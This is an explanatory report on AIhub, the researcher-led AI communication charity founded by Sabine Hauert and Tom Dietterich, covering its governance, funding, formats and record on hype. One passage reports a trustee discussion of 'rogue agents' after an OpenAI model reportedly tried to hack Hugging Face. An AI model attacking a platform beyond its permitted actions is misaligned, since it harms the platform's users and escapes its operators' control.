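# AIhub and Sabine Hauert's model of researcher-led AI communication

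## What is AIhub, and who founded, governs and pays for it?

AIhub (AIhub.org) is a free website where artificial intelligence (AI) researchers explain their field to technology enthusiasts and to one another through news, research summaries, interviews and opinion pieces. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, and Tom Dietterich, now an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, founded the site, which officially opened in January 2020. A small UK charity, the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence (AUAI), runs it. The charity has two editors and an unpaid board of academics, and its income in 2024 was about £65,000. Scientific societies and conference bodies in AI and robotics back AIhub. Most of the published information about AIhub comes from the site itself or its backers. The main outside record is the public register of the Charity Commission,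 which regulates charities in England and Wales.

### Hauert, Robohub and the 2015 essay

Hauert is Professor of Swarm Engineering at Bristol, where she designs large groups of simple machines that do together what none could do alone. According to Robohub's *Sabine Hauert* profile, at MIT she worked on swarms of nanoparticles for treating cancer, and at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, on swarms of flying robots. She also co-founded Robohub, an older website where roboticists write about their own work.

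AIhub is based on much the same idea as the earlier Robohub. Robohub's founders believed that experts are ideally placed to speak to the public about their field, but that many need help to do it. Robohub complained that while researchers discussed hardware and algorithms, "the rest of the world is worried about drones and jobs." So it gave roboticists a platform and editors to help them tell their stories in their own words.

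Hauert's short essay "Shape the debate, don't shy from it" appeared in *Nature* in May 2015. It was part of *Robotics* (2015), a feature in which four researchers each described a concern about intelligent machines and a way to reduce the risk to society. Hauert was concerned that some researchers, irked by headlines that spread fear or promised too much, had stopped talking to the press and the public altogether. The public includes the taxpayers who fund research and the policymakers who regulate it, and she argued that if researchers withdrew, these people would hear a one-sided story about lost jobs and machines out of control. She thought researchers should use blogs, videos and social media to explain the technology's advances and limits themselves.

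Hauert gave several reasons why so few researchers did. Many had never written a blog post or made a video. They lacked time for outreach, a following took years to build, and the committees that decide on grants and tenure gave little credit for any of it. Robohub could offer training and an existing audience, but Hauert wanted a larger effort in which AI and robotics organisations worldwide would pool a small part of their budgets (she suggested 0.1 per cent), replacing many scattered outreach projects that hardly anyone saw. AIhub resembles a modest version of that proposal, with several societies supporting one shared outlet.

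Hauert wanted to counter hype, meaning claims that inflate what a technology can do or will do. Her essay objected both to hype that promises benefits and to hype that threatens harm. A warning about AI is hype only if it overstates the danger, which is hard to judge. Researchers also have their own reasons to dislike inflated promises. Carles Sierra, a founding trustee of AUAI who directed the AI institute of Spain's national research council, told Rey Cao in *A new international platform for contrasting and communicating the progress* that AI had been through many "winters", periods of disappointment over expectations that the field had not met. He said researchers had a duty not to let society think that every advance is revolutionary and immediate.

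### From a conversation to a charity

Hauert and Dietterich met at AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in about 2016, when Dietterich was leading the society. According to *Launching AIhub.org* (Hauert and Dietterich, 2020), they began to discuss how to improve public understanding of AI, and then spent "quite some time" gathering support from the leading organisations. They also wrote that Hauert had just published an article in *Science* on how researchers could join the public debate. The essay that fits the date and description appeared in *Nature*, so they probably named the wrong journal.

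Several dates circulate for AIhub's launch because the site opened in stages. On 14 June 2019 RoboCup, the international robotics competition best known for robot football, announced in *AIhub has been launched!* (2019) that the new non-profit existed and was looking for contributors. Three months later, in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, Koenig, Das and colleagues (2019) still expected the site to come online that summer or autumn. They were officers of ACM SIGAI, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the large international computing society. They called SIGAI a founding member of "AI Hub" and described the site as a sibling to Robohub. Specialists would check that incoming articles were truthful, fair and balanced, and in-house editors would edit the language. Robohub describes itself in almost the same words, which suggests that the founders carried its model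 over quite directly.

The legal body, AUAI, came last, becoming a company on 23 December 2019. Lucy Smith, a physicist by training with a decade of experience as a scientific editor, started as full-time managing editor in January 2020, and Hauert and Dietterich announced the official launch on 27 January. The company changed its articles in early March 2021, and the Charity Commission's *Governance* entry shows that it became a registered charity on 17 March. AUAI has since also taken over the management of Robohub, which is older than AIhub.

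As a charitable company of this type, AUAI has no shareholders and may spend its money only on its charitable purposes, or "objects". According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry, these are broadly to educate the public about AI, including its science, uses and ethics, and to give away good research and readable information about that research. The objects don't include reducing hype, an aim that comes from the founders' announcements. The charity could therefore meet its legal purpose without showing that anyone's expectations of AI had become more realistic.

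### Trustees and editors

Hauert's title varies with the source. AIhub calls her and Dietterich its executive trustees. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* list names her as chair, appointed on the day the company was formed. Robohub's team page lists her as president and co-founder, but her newer profile there lists her as executive trustee of both Robohub and AIhub.

The board of trustees, which is legally responsible for the charity, has shrunk since the launch. Hauert and Dietterich named ten trustees in January 2020: five in the United States, four in Europe and one in China. By April 2021 there were eleven, after Holger Hoos joined on behalf of CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories. AIhub now lists seven: Hauert, Dietterich, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin, Sanmay Das of Virginia Tech, Rina Dechter of the University of California, Irvine, Michael Littman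 of Brown University and Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen. Five of the seven work in the United States, and only Hauert works in Britain.

The official list of trustees differs slightly. In January 2026 it had six names and did not include Biswas. An earlier copy from July 2025, the Charity Commission's *Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* entry, had five and did not include Das or Slavkovik. The register now gives their appointment dates as January 2020 and January 2025, respectively. Trustees are responsible for keeping these details current, so the most likely explanation is late paperwork. The register is therefore a poor guide to who sat on the board in a given month.

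Smith, now senior managing editor, and Ella Scallan, the assistant editor, do the daily work. Scallan studied mathematics and chemistry at Leeds and developed AI algorithms for healthcare as a research assistant before she became an editor. Both names also appear on Robohub, so they look after both sites. The trustees are unpaid, and no employee receives more than £60,000, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview* for 2024.

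### Supporters and money

AUAI's supporting organisations are the scientific societies and conference bodies that lend it their names and, in at least some cases, their help. RoboCup published a list of them in 2019, Hauert and Dietterich did so in 2020, and AIhub did so in its charity announcement, *Leading organisations form new charity to advance public understanding of artificial intelligence* (2021). These lists differ from one another and from the list on the two sites in 2026.

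| Organisation | What it is | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Scientific society for AI, with a large annual conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACM SIGAI | AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIJ/IJCAI | The *Artificial Intelligence Journal* and the International Joint Conferences on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
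| IMLS/ICML | International Machine Learning Society and its conference | Yes, as IMLS | Yes, as IMLS | Yes, as ICML | Yes, as ICML |
| RoboCup | International robotics competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NeurIPS | Major machine-learning conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Royal Society | Britain's national academy of sciences | Yes | No | No | No |
| CLAIRE | European network of AI laboratories | No | No | Yes | No |
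| EurAI | European Association for Artificial Intelligence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE RAS | Robotics and automation society of the engineers' body IEEE | No | No | No | Yes |

Five backers have stayed throughout. The Royal Society, the only backer on the 2019 list from outside computing and robotics, had left by the official launch. NeurIPS and CLAIRE left the list after 2021, and neither they nor AIhub have publicly explained why. The one new backer is IEEE RAS, a robotics society, and AIhub now shares its list of backers with Robohub.

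The charity's income and spending are small. Open Charities, a website that republishes official data, lists both to the pound in its entry on the charity, *Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. The last column is the difference between them.

| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £54,008 | £51,097 | £2,911 |
| 2022 | £68,335 | £65,840 | £2,495 |
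| 2023 | £89,870 | £56,534 | £33,336 |
| 2024 | £64,837 | £61,429 | £3,408 |

AUAI's income rose by nearly a third in 2023 and fell by more than a quarter in 2024, while its spending fell by about 14 per cent and then rose by about 9 per cent. Over the four years it took in £42,150 more than it spent, which would cover about eight months of spending at the 2024 rate. Nearly four-fifths of that surplus comes from 2023. The 2024 accounts were still the latest on the register in June 2026. In earlier years the charity filed on time, in October.

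AIhub's sources of money are less clear. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* lists no government grants or contracts in any of the four years, and no AI company appears on any of the four lists of supporters. The societies are the obvious remaining source, but the published totals do not show how much each one pays, or whether all of them pay. Some support comes in kind. Koenig and colleagues promised that SIGAI would supply AIhub with content and receive AI news for its own members in return. At least one backer, the Artificial Intelligence Journal, has a budget for this sort of work. According to its *Funding Opportunities for Promoting AI Research*, the editorial board can spend around €240,000 a year on promoting and disseminating AI research, and it awards most of the money through open competitions. This budget, which comes from an arrangement with the journal's publisher,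 Elsevier, is about three times AUAI's entire income.

### How independent is it?

Hauert and Dietterich wrote in 2020 that they had set up AUAI as an independent association "to ensure fair and impartial coverage of artificial intelligence." RoboCup repeated the claim a few weeks later in *Leading organizations join forces to improve understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Neither announcement specified what the association would be independent of.

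The main reason to doubt AIhub's independence is that, in its charity announcement, AIhub described the trustees of 2021 as "appointed to represent each supporting organisation". These organisations run the conferences that AIhub reports on, and their members write for the site and give it interviews. AIhub now lists its trustees by university and does not say whom they represent, so the arrangement may have changed.

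AUAI has close ties to SIGAI, one of its backers. SIGAI's members elected Das as their chair in 2019, and he became a trustee of AUAI the following January. Scallan, one of the charity's two editors, is also editor-in-chief of SIGAI's quarterly newsletter, *AI Matters*. ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2026) page lists her affiliation as AUAI and includes Das on the editorial board. AIhub discloses her newsletter post in its *Ella Scallan* profile. Nobody has shown that these ties have influenced any article, but they would make it awkward to commission a critical one about SIGAI.

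Having many backers and being run by a separate charity gives AIhub some protection against depending on any one of them. In law, the trustees run AUAI on behalf of the general public, its beneficiaries, and a trustee nominated by a society owes the charity the same duty as any other. AIhub has also continued after three names disappeared from its list of supporters. If the seven current supporters had paid equal shares of the 2024 income, each would have given about £9,300, and the accumulated surplus could have replaced one of them for more than four years. But the protection is much weaker if one society provides half the money, and only a breakdown of income by donor would show whether one does.

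Recent coverage gives the reply a little more support. In early December 2026, AIhub published an interview about work for that year's NeurIPS, a conference no longer on AIhub's list of supporters. The day before, it had published an interview with the winners of a best-paper award at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics that SIGAI helped to found. Two posts are a tiny sample, but a conference evidently does not have to be a listed supporter for AIhub to cover it.

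The societies that back AIhub have different specialities and compete for papers and members, but they all gain if the public thinks well of AI and robotics research, and having many backers does not offset that shared interest. AAAI openly lists promoting AI research among its goals, alongside increasing public understanding of AI, and ACM SIGAI exists to "promote and support the growth and application" of AI across computing. Robohub went further and wrote that robotics experts have "a deep vested interest" in joining the public conversation. AUAI can fairly claim independence from governments and probably from any one society, and no AI company is among its named backers. It is not independent of the AI research profession, though Hauert's 2015 plan did not require this, since she wanted the profession to pay for a voice of its own. All seven people on the board that AIhub lists work at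 universities, and none represents readers.

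## Who writes AIhub's articles, and whom do they reach?

AI researchers write some of AIhub's articles, but more often they answer an editor's questions, or their work appears in a piece that another outlet has already edited. AIhub's two *timeline* pages list all 206 posts from January to October 2026, with dates and bylines. Just 13 carried only the names of researchers writing about their own subject. AIhub's intended readers are now mostly people who already follow technology. It hopes mainstream media will carry its articles to everyone else, but it offers no evidence on its site that they do.

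### From proposal to publication

Either a contributor or an editor can start an article. According to AIhub's *contribute* page, researchers can email Smith or Scallan a paper summary, a conference report, an opinion piece, a tutorial, a podcast or a video. Members of the public can send questions about AI or stories of how it affects them, though no title on the 2026 timeline looks like either. The editors seek out people to interview, often at conferences.

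Apart from banning AI-generated content, AIhub doesn't tell contributors how it decides whether to accept a piece. Its current instructions to them don't mention the specialist checks that SIGAI's officers expected in 2019, though the trustees or other experts may still read articles before publication.

In *Fancy writing for AIhub?*, the editor Smith (2022) offered to discuss ideas online or by email, advise on science communication and help with editing. Scallan, also an editor, says in her AIhub profile that her job is to help researchers turn complex ideas into clear stories. Neither explains how much a text usually changes, or whether the researcher approves the final version.

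Once an article is online, the editors may put it in the monthly digest, which mixes AIhub's own stories with outside material. *AIhub monthly digest* (Smith, 2026) included November's interviews and trustee discussions, a new report on AI ethics, a blog post about Waymo's troubled recalls and a video about an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At the launch, Hauert and Dietterich promised a weekly email newsletter and updates on Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn. AIhub now runs its newsletter on Substack, a publishing platform.

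### The formats

AIhub publishes in several formats. The examples below, all from 2026, come from the timeline, AIhub's *articles* and *AAAI* pages, and the lists of recent posts elsewhere on the site.

| Format | Recent example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Paper summary | "How much can fair budget-division rules resist manipulation?" (17 September) | Three researchers explain their own prize-winning conference paper |
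| Interview | "Interview with Minji Park" (6 November) | A PhD student answers Smith's questions about keeping language models up to date |
| Conference report | "Yolanda Gil on improving workflows with AI" (28 April) | Smith reports an invited talk at the AAAI conference |
| Opinion | "Rogue AI" (26 November) | Four trustees and another researcher discuss a question from Smith |
| Tutorial | "Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here" (1 December) | A report on a machine-ethics tutorial at the University of Manchester |
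| Podcast | "Data Collective with E.M. Lewis-Jong" (9 September) | An episode of the independent *Machine Ethics* podcast |
| Video | "AAAI presidential panel – AI evaluation" (21 September) | A panel discussion from AAAI, which Smith posted |

The opinion example belongs to the coffee corner series, which AIhub (2026) describes as capturing "the musings of AI experts over a short conversation". AIhub gets its podcasts from other producers, and all 13 episodes it posted between January and October came from three shows.

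### How the interviews work

AIhub's interviews with doctoral students show most clearly how the editor and researcher divide the work. In September 2026, Smith began a series of interviews with students from the doctoral consortium of IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference. At the consortium, PhD students present their thesis plans and get advice from senior researchers.

*Interview with Yash Saxena* (Smith, 2026) started the series with a student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Saxena works on AI systems that search outside documents before answering a question, and he wants people to be able to trace each claim to its evidence. Smith asked what his PhD was about, what he had done so far, which part had interested him most and what he would do next. She also asked about the consortium and why he had chosen AI. These questions would suit almost any student, and they give the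 series a common format.

Saxena supplied all the technical content. He described a test of retrieval and citation on more than 20,000 scientific papers, and a method called METEORA that selects the passages a model should use. He also explained a problem that a non-specialist could easily miss. A model can write its answer first and then search for a source that supports it, so even a correct citation may not show where the answer came from.

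Saxena's account of METEORA shows a weakness of the format. He said that it had improved answer accuracy by 33.34 per cent across six datasets while using about half as many passages. He did not say what he had compared it with, or whether the figure meant percentage points or a relative gain, and Smith did not ask. Readers get the researcher's own version of the result and would have to go to the paper to judge it.

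Other interviews follow the conversation more closely. In *Controllable AI and the power of local knowledge*, Scallan (2026) talked to Carmen Amo Alonso, who applies control theory to AI. Engineers use the same mathematics to keep aircraft stable. When Scallan asked for an example of a control that makes AI safer, Amo Alonso replied that a language model computes its output through a sequence of layers, and that she tries to detect undesirable behaviour early in that sequence and correct it before the output appears. Without Scallan's question, readers might have got only the general idea of AI with "knobs".

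The editors also choose whom to interview, partly from researchers whom the societies that back AIhub have already selected. Saxena's consortium belonged to the IJCAI conference, and AIhub ran a separate series with students from a consortium that AAAI and SIGAI hold. In *Interview with Sarah Alyami*, Scallan (2026) spoke to a researcher on sign-language recognition who had received an honourable mention in the same two societies' dissertation award. The interview first appeared in SIGAI's newsletter, which Scallan edits. This is a sensible way for a staff of two to find good young researchers, but students whom no conference or prize committee has picked are less likely to be interviewed.

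### Ambassadors, training and AI-written text

AIhub recruits volunteers, called ambassadors, to add to its pool of writers. In 2022, Smith called for PhD students and researchers who would ideally produce a series of posts. They could explain a piece of research, interview someone, review a book or cover a conference session, in text, audio or video. On its current page for the scheme, AIhub describes the ambassadors as students and early-career researchers and offers them training. Earlier ambassadors produced interviews, summaries, social media round-ups and opinion pieces, but AIhub doesn't say on that page how many ambassadors there were.

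AIhub also trains researchers who may never write for it. By April 2021 it was trying out a free workshop with Robohub, and it ran sessions at the AAAI conference in February 2024 and January 2026. According to AIhub's *Science communication for AI researchers* page, Smith gave an hour's talk at the 2024 session in Vancouver, then spent two hours helping people one to one. She taught researchers to outline the key points of their research, use the outline unchanged as a social media post, and then expand it into a full article. The session also covered finding images and avoiding hype.

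For researchers who didn't want to explain their work themselves, Smith planned to advise on approaching science communicators who might do it for them. This is practical and fits the obstacles to outreach that Hauert described in 2015, but it conflicts somewhat with the idea that experts should speak to the public directly.

AIhub does not accept AI-generated content. Contributors may use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to support their writing, but they must disclose where they have used AI. AIhub must have added this policy after 1 April 2026, because an earlier copy of its contribute page linked to an article from that date but had no AI policy. The two-sentence policy does not define where support ends and generation begins, which is hard to decide when a researcher supplies the facts and a model writes most of the sentences. AIhub also gives no method for checking,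 so the rule seems to depend largely on contributors' honesty.

### "Without filter or intermediary"

When AIhub launched in 2020, Hauert and Dietterich wrote that people working directly in the field produced all of its information, "without filter or intermediary". AIhub repeated the claim in April 2021, when it announced its charity status. Taken literally, the claim was never accurate. Smith, a professional editor, wrote and edited for the site from the start. AIhub's timeline for that period also includes news from university press offices and, seven weeks before the 2021 announcement, an article from The Conversation.

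The Conversation is a news site where academics write for the public. According to its AIhub profile, *The Conversation*, a team of professional editors works with the academics. The researcher writes the article, an editor helps shape it, and AIhub's staff then decide whether to republish it.

Sorting the 2026 posts by title and byline shows roughly how much of the site comes from each kind of source. A few posts could fit more than one category.

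| Kind of post | October 2026 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews by AIhub's staff | 6 | 43 |
| News from universities and research magazines | 4 | 30 |
| Articles from The Conversation | 5 | 24 |
| Articles by researchers under their own names | 1 | 13 |
| Podcasts from other producers | 0 | 13 |
| Everything else | 6 | 83 |
| Total | 22 | 206 |

The last group includes digests, seminar lists, award notices, conference reports and coffee corners. It also includes seven posts from the blogs of AI groups at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, where researchers write about their own work, so the count of 13 articles somewhat understates how much researchers write. October had an unusually large number of articles from The Conversation. November had at least 16 posts, including four interviews and two coffee corners.

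A weaker version of the promise is still true. In an interview, a paper summary or an article from The Conversation, a named expert is the source or the author, and no reporter chooses the angle alone. A researcher whose words appear at length under her own name also has more control than one quoted for a sentence in a newspaper, and readers know whose view they are getting. That may be most of what matters to a specialist worried about distortion. AIhub's own wording is now milder too, as its *about* page offers information "direct from AI experts" and doesn't mention filters or intermediaries.

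University news fits even the weaker version badly. These posts carry an institution's name, and a university has an interest in making its research look important. Dietterich complained in the 2021 announcement that much public information about AI was sensationalised, partly because "research institutions and scientists are trying to gain attention". Yet about one post in seven in 2026 came from a university's news service or a research magazine. AIhub's editors may well pick the sober ones, but they are then filtering university news, which is probably useful.

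### Output and readers

AIhub counted over 230 posts by more than 100 contributors from 20 countries in 2020, its first full year. It published 206 posts in the first ten months of 2026, a rate of about 247 a year, so output has hardly changed. No comparable recent figure exists for contributors or countries. Post counts are also a poor measure of success, because a list of upcoming seminars counts the same as a long interview.

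AIhub's intended readers have changed more than its output. In 2020 Hauert and Dietterich wanted to connect the AI community to the public, so that everyone could take part in discussing how society uses AI. A year later AIhub still hoped everyone would be able to learn about the field. According to its *about* page, AIhub now writes for "curious technology enthusiasts and the AI community" and aims to reach the general public through mainstream media coverage of its articles. Robohub's *about* page describes the same plan, with the robotics community in place of the AI community.

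The new description suits the site better. Few people outside the field need a call for nominations for an award in autonomous agents, or a preview of a conference programme. The posts with the most obvious general appeal, such as "Three ways to avoid being fooled by AI slop" and "Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?", tend to come from another outlet, The Conversation, where professional editors have already worked on them.

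Reaching the public now depends on the media, and AIhub has made it fairly easy for them to reuse its work. Under AIhub's *republishing guidelines*, adapted from The Conversation's, anyone may reprint most articles for free if they credit the author and link to the original. They may adjust details such as dates and spelling but may not cut passages without permission. An outlet short of space can print the opening and link to the rest. Regular republishing requires an agreement with AIhub. These terms protect researchers from having their words changed, which was much of the point of the site. However, a newspaper that wants 500 words from a 2,000-word interview would have to ask first.

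It is unknown whether newspapers and broadcasters take up the offer. AIhub's descriptions of its work include no visitor numbers, subscriber count or list of media coverage. The republishing visible on its timeline is by AIhub itself, of articles from The Conversation and university news services. Smith and her Robohub colleagues have made a training video in which Evan Ackerman, a senior editor at the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, discusses how researchers should approach the media, so AIhub is at least preparing researchers to do that. However, *IEEE Spectrum* is itself written for people interested in technology.

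## Does having researchers write about AI reduce hype?

Having researchers write about AI probably makes some articles more accurate, but there appears to be no published test of whether AIhub gives its readers more realistic expectations of AI. Researchers usually understand their own systems better than reporters do. But they also produce hype, sometimes without meaning to, so how their articles are edited may matter as much as who wrote them.

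### AIhub's argument

In its 2021 charity announcement, AIhub presented researcher authorship as a way "to reduce hype and report accurately". It did not spell out the whole argument, but its statements imply four steps:

1. Researchers know what their systems can and can't do.
2. If they speak to readers directly, nobody in between can distort the message.
3. Readers come away with realistic hopes and fears.
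4. Society can then discuss AI sensibly.

The trustees wrote in AIhub's *How to avoid hype when promoting your AI research* (2021) that hype inflates expectations, causes unnecessary fear and distracts people from the technology that actually exists.

Having researchers write about AI could plausibly reduce hype, because the person who built a system usually knows about the failed runs and the carefully arranged demonstration. But she also has to be willing to mention them. Dietterich named two sources of sensationalism, science fiction and attention-seeking scientists and institutions, and the second is a reason to doubt that researchers are always willing. If he was right, removing the reporter removes one source of distortion but leaves nobody to check the attention-seeking researchers. The "dispassionate, fair coverage" of AI's advances and shortcomings that he promised would need editors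 to restrain some researchers.

Dietterich also said that AIhub covered the full range of AI methods, not only the latest results from neural networks, the technology behind chatbots. This may be a sounder argument, because the choice of subjects can create hype even when every article is accurate. In November 2026, for example, AIhub interviewed Gene Freuder about constraint programming, in which a programmer states the rules that a solution must satisfy and the computer searches for one. Such an interview broadens a reader's picture of AI even if the researcher is boastful.

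### Researchers as a source of hype

Thais (2024) argued in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that researchers bear much of the responsibility for AI hype. She defined hype as any claim about AI's performance or abilities that lacks support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. This is broader than the usual meaning, since it can include claims that later turn out to be true. Thais considered claims that language models can reason unsupported, but these look much less inflated now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

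Her account of how researchers mislead people has proved more accurate. Some do it in good faith, because they misunderstand their own results. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but other researchers then found that it had relied on accidental patterns in the test's wording. Anyone who had reported the score as evidence of comprehension would have been wrong without exaggerating. A tool for reading medical scans may also work in the hospital that supplied its data and fail in another. AIhub's argument fails in such cases because its first step assumes that researchers know their systems' limits.

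Investors want novelty and quick returns, which gives researchers another reason to overstate how new their work is and to say less about its safety and reliability. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and many leading academics received support from technology companies. Thais also gave examples of inflated language in research papers, including one that described a Go-playing system as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it.

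Thais collected examples and did not measure how often researchers exaggerate, or whether they do it more than journalists. Petroc Sumner and colleagues did measure exaggeration in health press releases, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (*BMJ*, 2014). They compared 462 releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and the 668 news stories that followed. Forty per cent of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, and about a third made a stronger claim about cause and effect. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not.

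The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases misled the reporters, and AI may differ from medicine. But it suggests that much exaggeration starts inside universities, whose news AIhub republishes. It also suggests that reporters often stay accurate when their source is accurate, which is encouraging for AIhub's team, who hope the media will pick up the site's articles.

For *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues interviewed 108 AI researchers about how they communicate. The difficulties they explored included dealing with hype, explaining technical knowledge and the pressure to publish. Some researchers made videos or used social media. The study was qualitative and the interviewers deliberately recommended none of these practices, so it describes what researchers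 do about hype but doesn't show whether their efforts work.

### The two guides

In October 2021, AIhub's trustees published ten tips that address many of the same problems. They advised researchers to keep their claims specific, explain what problem the work is meant to solve, avoid words like "best" and "first" without supporting context, and be clear about an experiment's limits, such as a demonstration's need for external sensors or motion capture. They accepted catchy headlines but put accuracy first.

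Researchers should also explain what data, algorithm and hardware they used, and be open about how much computing power the work required. They should say whether other scientists support the findings, through peer review or otherwise. The trustees preferred pictures from the research to pictures of science-fiction robots, and advised against describing machines as if they were people. They asked researchers to disclose funding and conflicts of interest, especially when industry is involved, and to keep personal attacks out of scientific debates.

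A month later, AIhub published a companion guide for readers, *How to spot AI hype* (2021), credited to Joe Daly, then its engagement manager. Much of it restates the same tips from the reader's side, but some of the advice is new. Readers should ask who benefits from a claim, for example when a robot vacuum cleaner company says that AI is the future of housework. They should examine claims they already agree with as carefully as claims they don't. If in doubt, they should look for the original paper.

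Daly's guide works less well where it relies on tone. He told readers to be wary of absolute or emotional language and to look for words such as "may" and "might". But cautious wording doesn't stop a claim from being misleading, and a true claim can sound sensational. "AI proves the most famous open problem in mathematics" would have failed several of his tests in November 2026. Asking who benefits and checking the source are more reliable because they concern the evidence.

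Neither guide mentions any check on whether AIhub's own contributors follow the advice, and AIhub's instructions to contributors don't mention one either. Smith teaches researchers to avoid hype, and the editors may apply the tips informally. But the editors published Yash Saxena's accuracy figure without a point of comparison, the sort of context the trustees had asked for.

The tip on anthropomorphism has proved hard to follow. In a November 2026 coffee corner, Smith asked the trustees whether it was right to speak of "rogue agents" after an OpenAI model tried to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to AIhub, Dietterich replied that the models were rogue "in some sense". He compared them to an ordinary program that damages a user's files before anyone can stop it, and to old computer viruses that are still on the internet. He thus kept the word while making clear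 that a program can do damage without human motives, which seems more useful to readers than banning the word.

In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) recommended a similar approach. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its researchers use "predict", "read" and "learn" in technical senses, but a listener may take these words to mean that a machine thinks. Wilson advised researchers to define these words or choose plainer ones. If someone describes a chatbot in human terms, the researcher should accept that the metaphor is natural and then explain what the system can't do. Wilson also suggested talking about older successes, such as spam filters and search engines, which show that research takes time to become useful.

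Wilson's advice rests on examples from research and the news, and he did not test it on an audience. He also conceded that one researcher's restraint is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. This is a good argument for a shared outlet like AIhub, because a researcher who tones down her claims may lose attention to colleagues who don't, while an outlet can apply the same standard to everyone who writes for it. The outlet would have to be prominent enough that researchers wanted to appear there. Wilson found little published guidance for his own field, but he had noticed AIhub's training work and cited a 2025 tutorial at the AAAI conference by a Smith who is almost certainly AIhub's editor.

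### A worked example: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns an equation connected with how prime numbers are spread out. It states that a certain class of the equation's solutions all lie on one vertical line. People had checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions, but there are infinitely many, so only a proof could show that the hypothesis is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude.

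The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and he wrote no conventional paper. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that they had verified the proof with several checking programs.

AIhub covered the news twice that month. On 24 November it ran an article that The Conversation had published two days earlier. On 27 November Smith put a two-sentence item in the monthly digest.

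The article follows the trustees' tips well. It introduced the hypothesis as one of the most important and famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong but accurate. Its headline gave the main limitation, calling the result "a proof no human can read". That is a slight exaggeration, since a trained person can read Lean, though nobody could get through 17 million lines of it. According to an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim runs to more than 17 million lines* (2026), the article also named Alpöge's employer, described the Lean code and reported that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had expressed confidence in the proof. These details meet the tips on methods, validation and conflicts of interest.

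The digest item follows the tips less well. Smith named Alpöge, linked to his statement and recommended a video of earlier interviews in which mathematicians had imagined such a proof. She did not mention Anthropic, Claude, the independent checks or the cost of the computing. A two-sentence item can't follow all ten tips, which the trustees wrote for researchers promoting their own work. But Smith could have added in a few words that Alpöge was an Anthropic employee announcing a success for an Anthropic model.

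AIhub also gave the AI model different amounts of credit in two places. In the introduction to the article, it said Alpöge had produced the proof "with the aid of an AI model", but in the digest it called the proof "predominantly generated by AI". Both descriptions avoid anthropomorphism, but a reader of both would not know how much of the work the model had done.

The clearest error came from the researcher himself. Alpöge's statement said that an English version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and the article in The Conversation repeated roughly that figure. On 23 November he admitted that it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the real length was about 60,000 pages. AIhub ran the article on 24 November, so its version was already wrong unless the editors had corrected the figure. The joke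 did little harm, but it is a counterexample to the idea that distortion comes from intermediaries, because the best-informed person in the story exaggerated fourfold when speaking directly to the public.

Academics can also frame results as strongly as headline writers do. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argued that a real proof must give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs do not. This is a serious position about what mathematics is for, but the inverted commas around "proof" could lead a casual reader to think that mathematicians doubted the result. AIhub took a calmer approach in an early December article with Ravi Vakil, who discussed how AI is speeding up mathematics and why human understanding still matters.

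### Do readers mainly lack information?

Even accurate articles might not lead to a sensible public discussion. Expecting them to do so relies on the deficit model, the assumption that public attitudes to science go wrong because people lack information, and that supplying it will fix them. People who study science communication mostly use the term as a criticism. Someone can understand a technology well and still object to who controls it or whom it harms, and more explanation won't necessarily change their mind. AIhub's trustees also wrote of "unnecessary fears" without saying who decides which fears are necessary.

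In one of Wilson's examples, people objected to AI research because they had learned the facts about it. Researchers secretly placed a chatbot on a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions, to study how persuasive it was. When the forum's moderators found out, they were shocked, asked the university for an apology and requested that the research go unpublished. Wilson also cited a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in their daily lives. He concluded that researchers should discuss misuse frankly and be ready to explain why some projects should never have started.

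AIhub can reasonably reply that it is meeting a demand for information. Hauert said in 2021 that the people she met had "a clear thirst to learn" about technologies such as AI but did not always know where to find reliable information. Meeting that demand is worthwhile even if ignorance doesn't explain all opposition to AI. AIhub also invites questions and stories from the public.

The invitation has not produced much dialogue. AIhub's 2026 titles don't visibly reflect it, and AIhub gives no example of a reader's concern changing what it covers. Its November digest linked to the *State of AI Ethics Report*, whose 91 contributors include organisers, public servants and workers as well as researchers, but readers had to leave AIhub to hear from them. Communication on the site itself runs almost entirely from researchers to readers. Answering one reader's question each month would be an easy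 way to start changing that.

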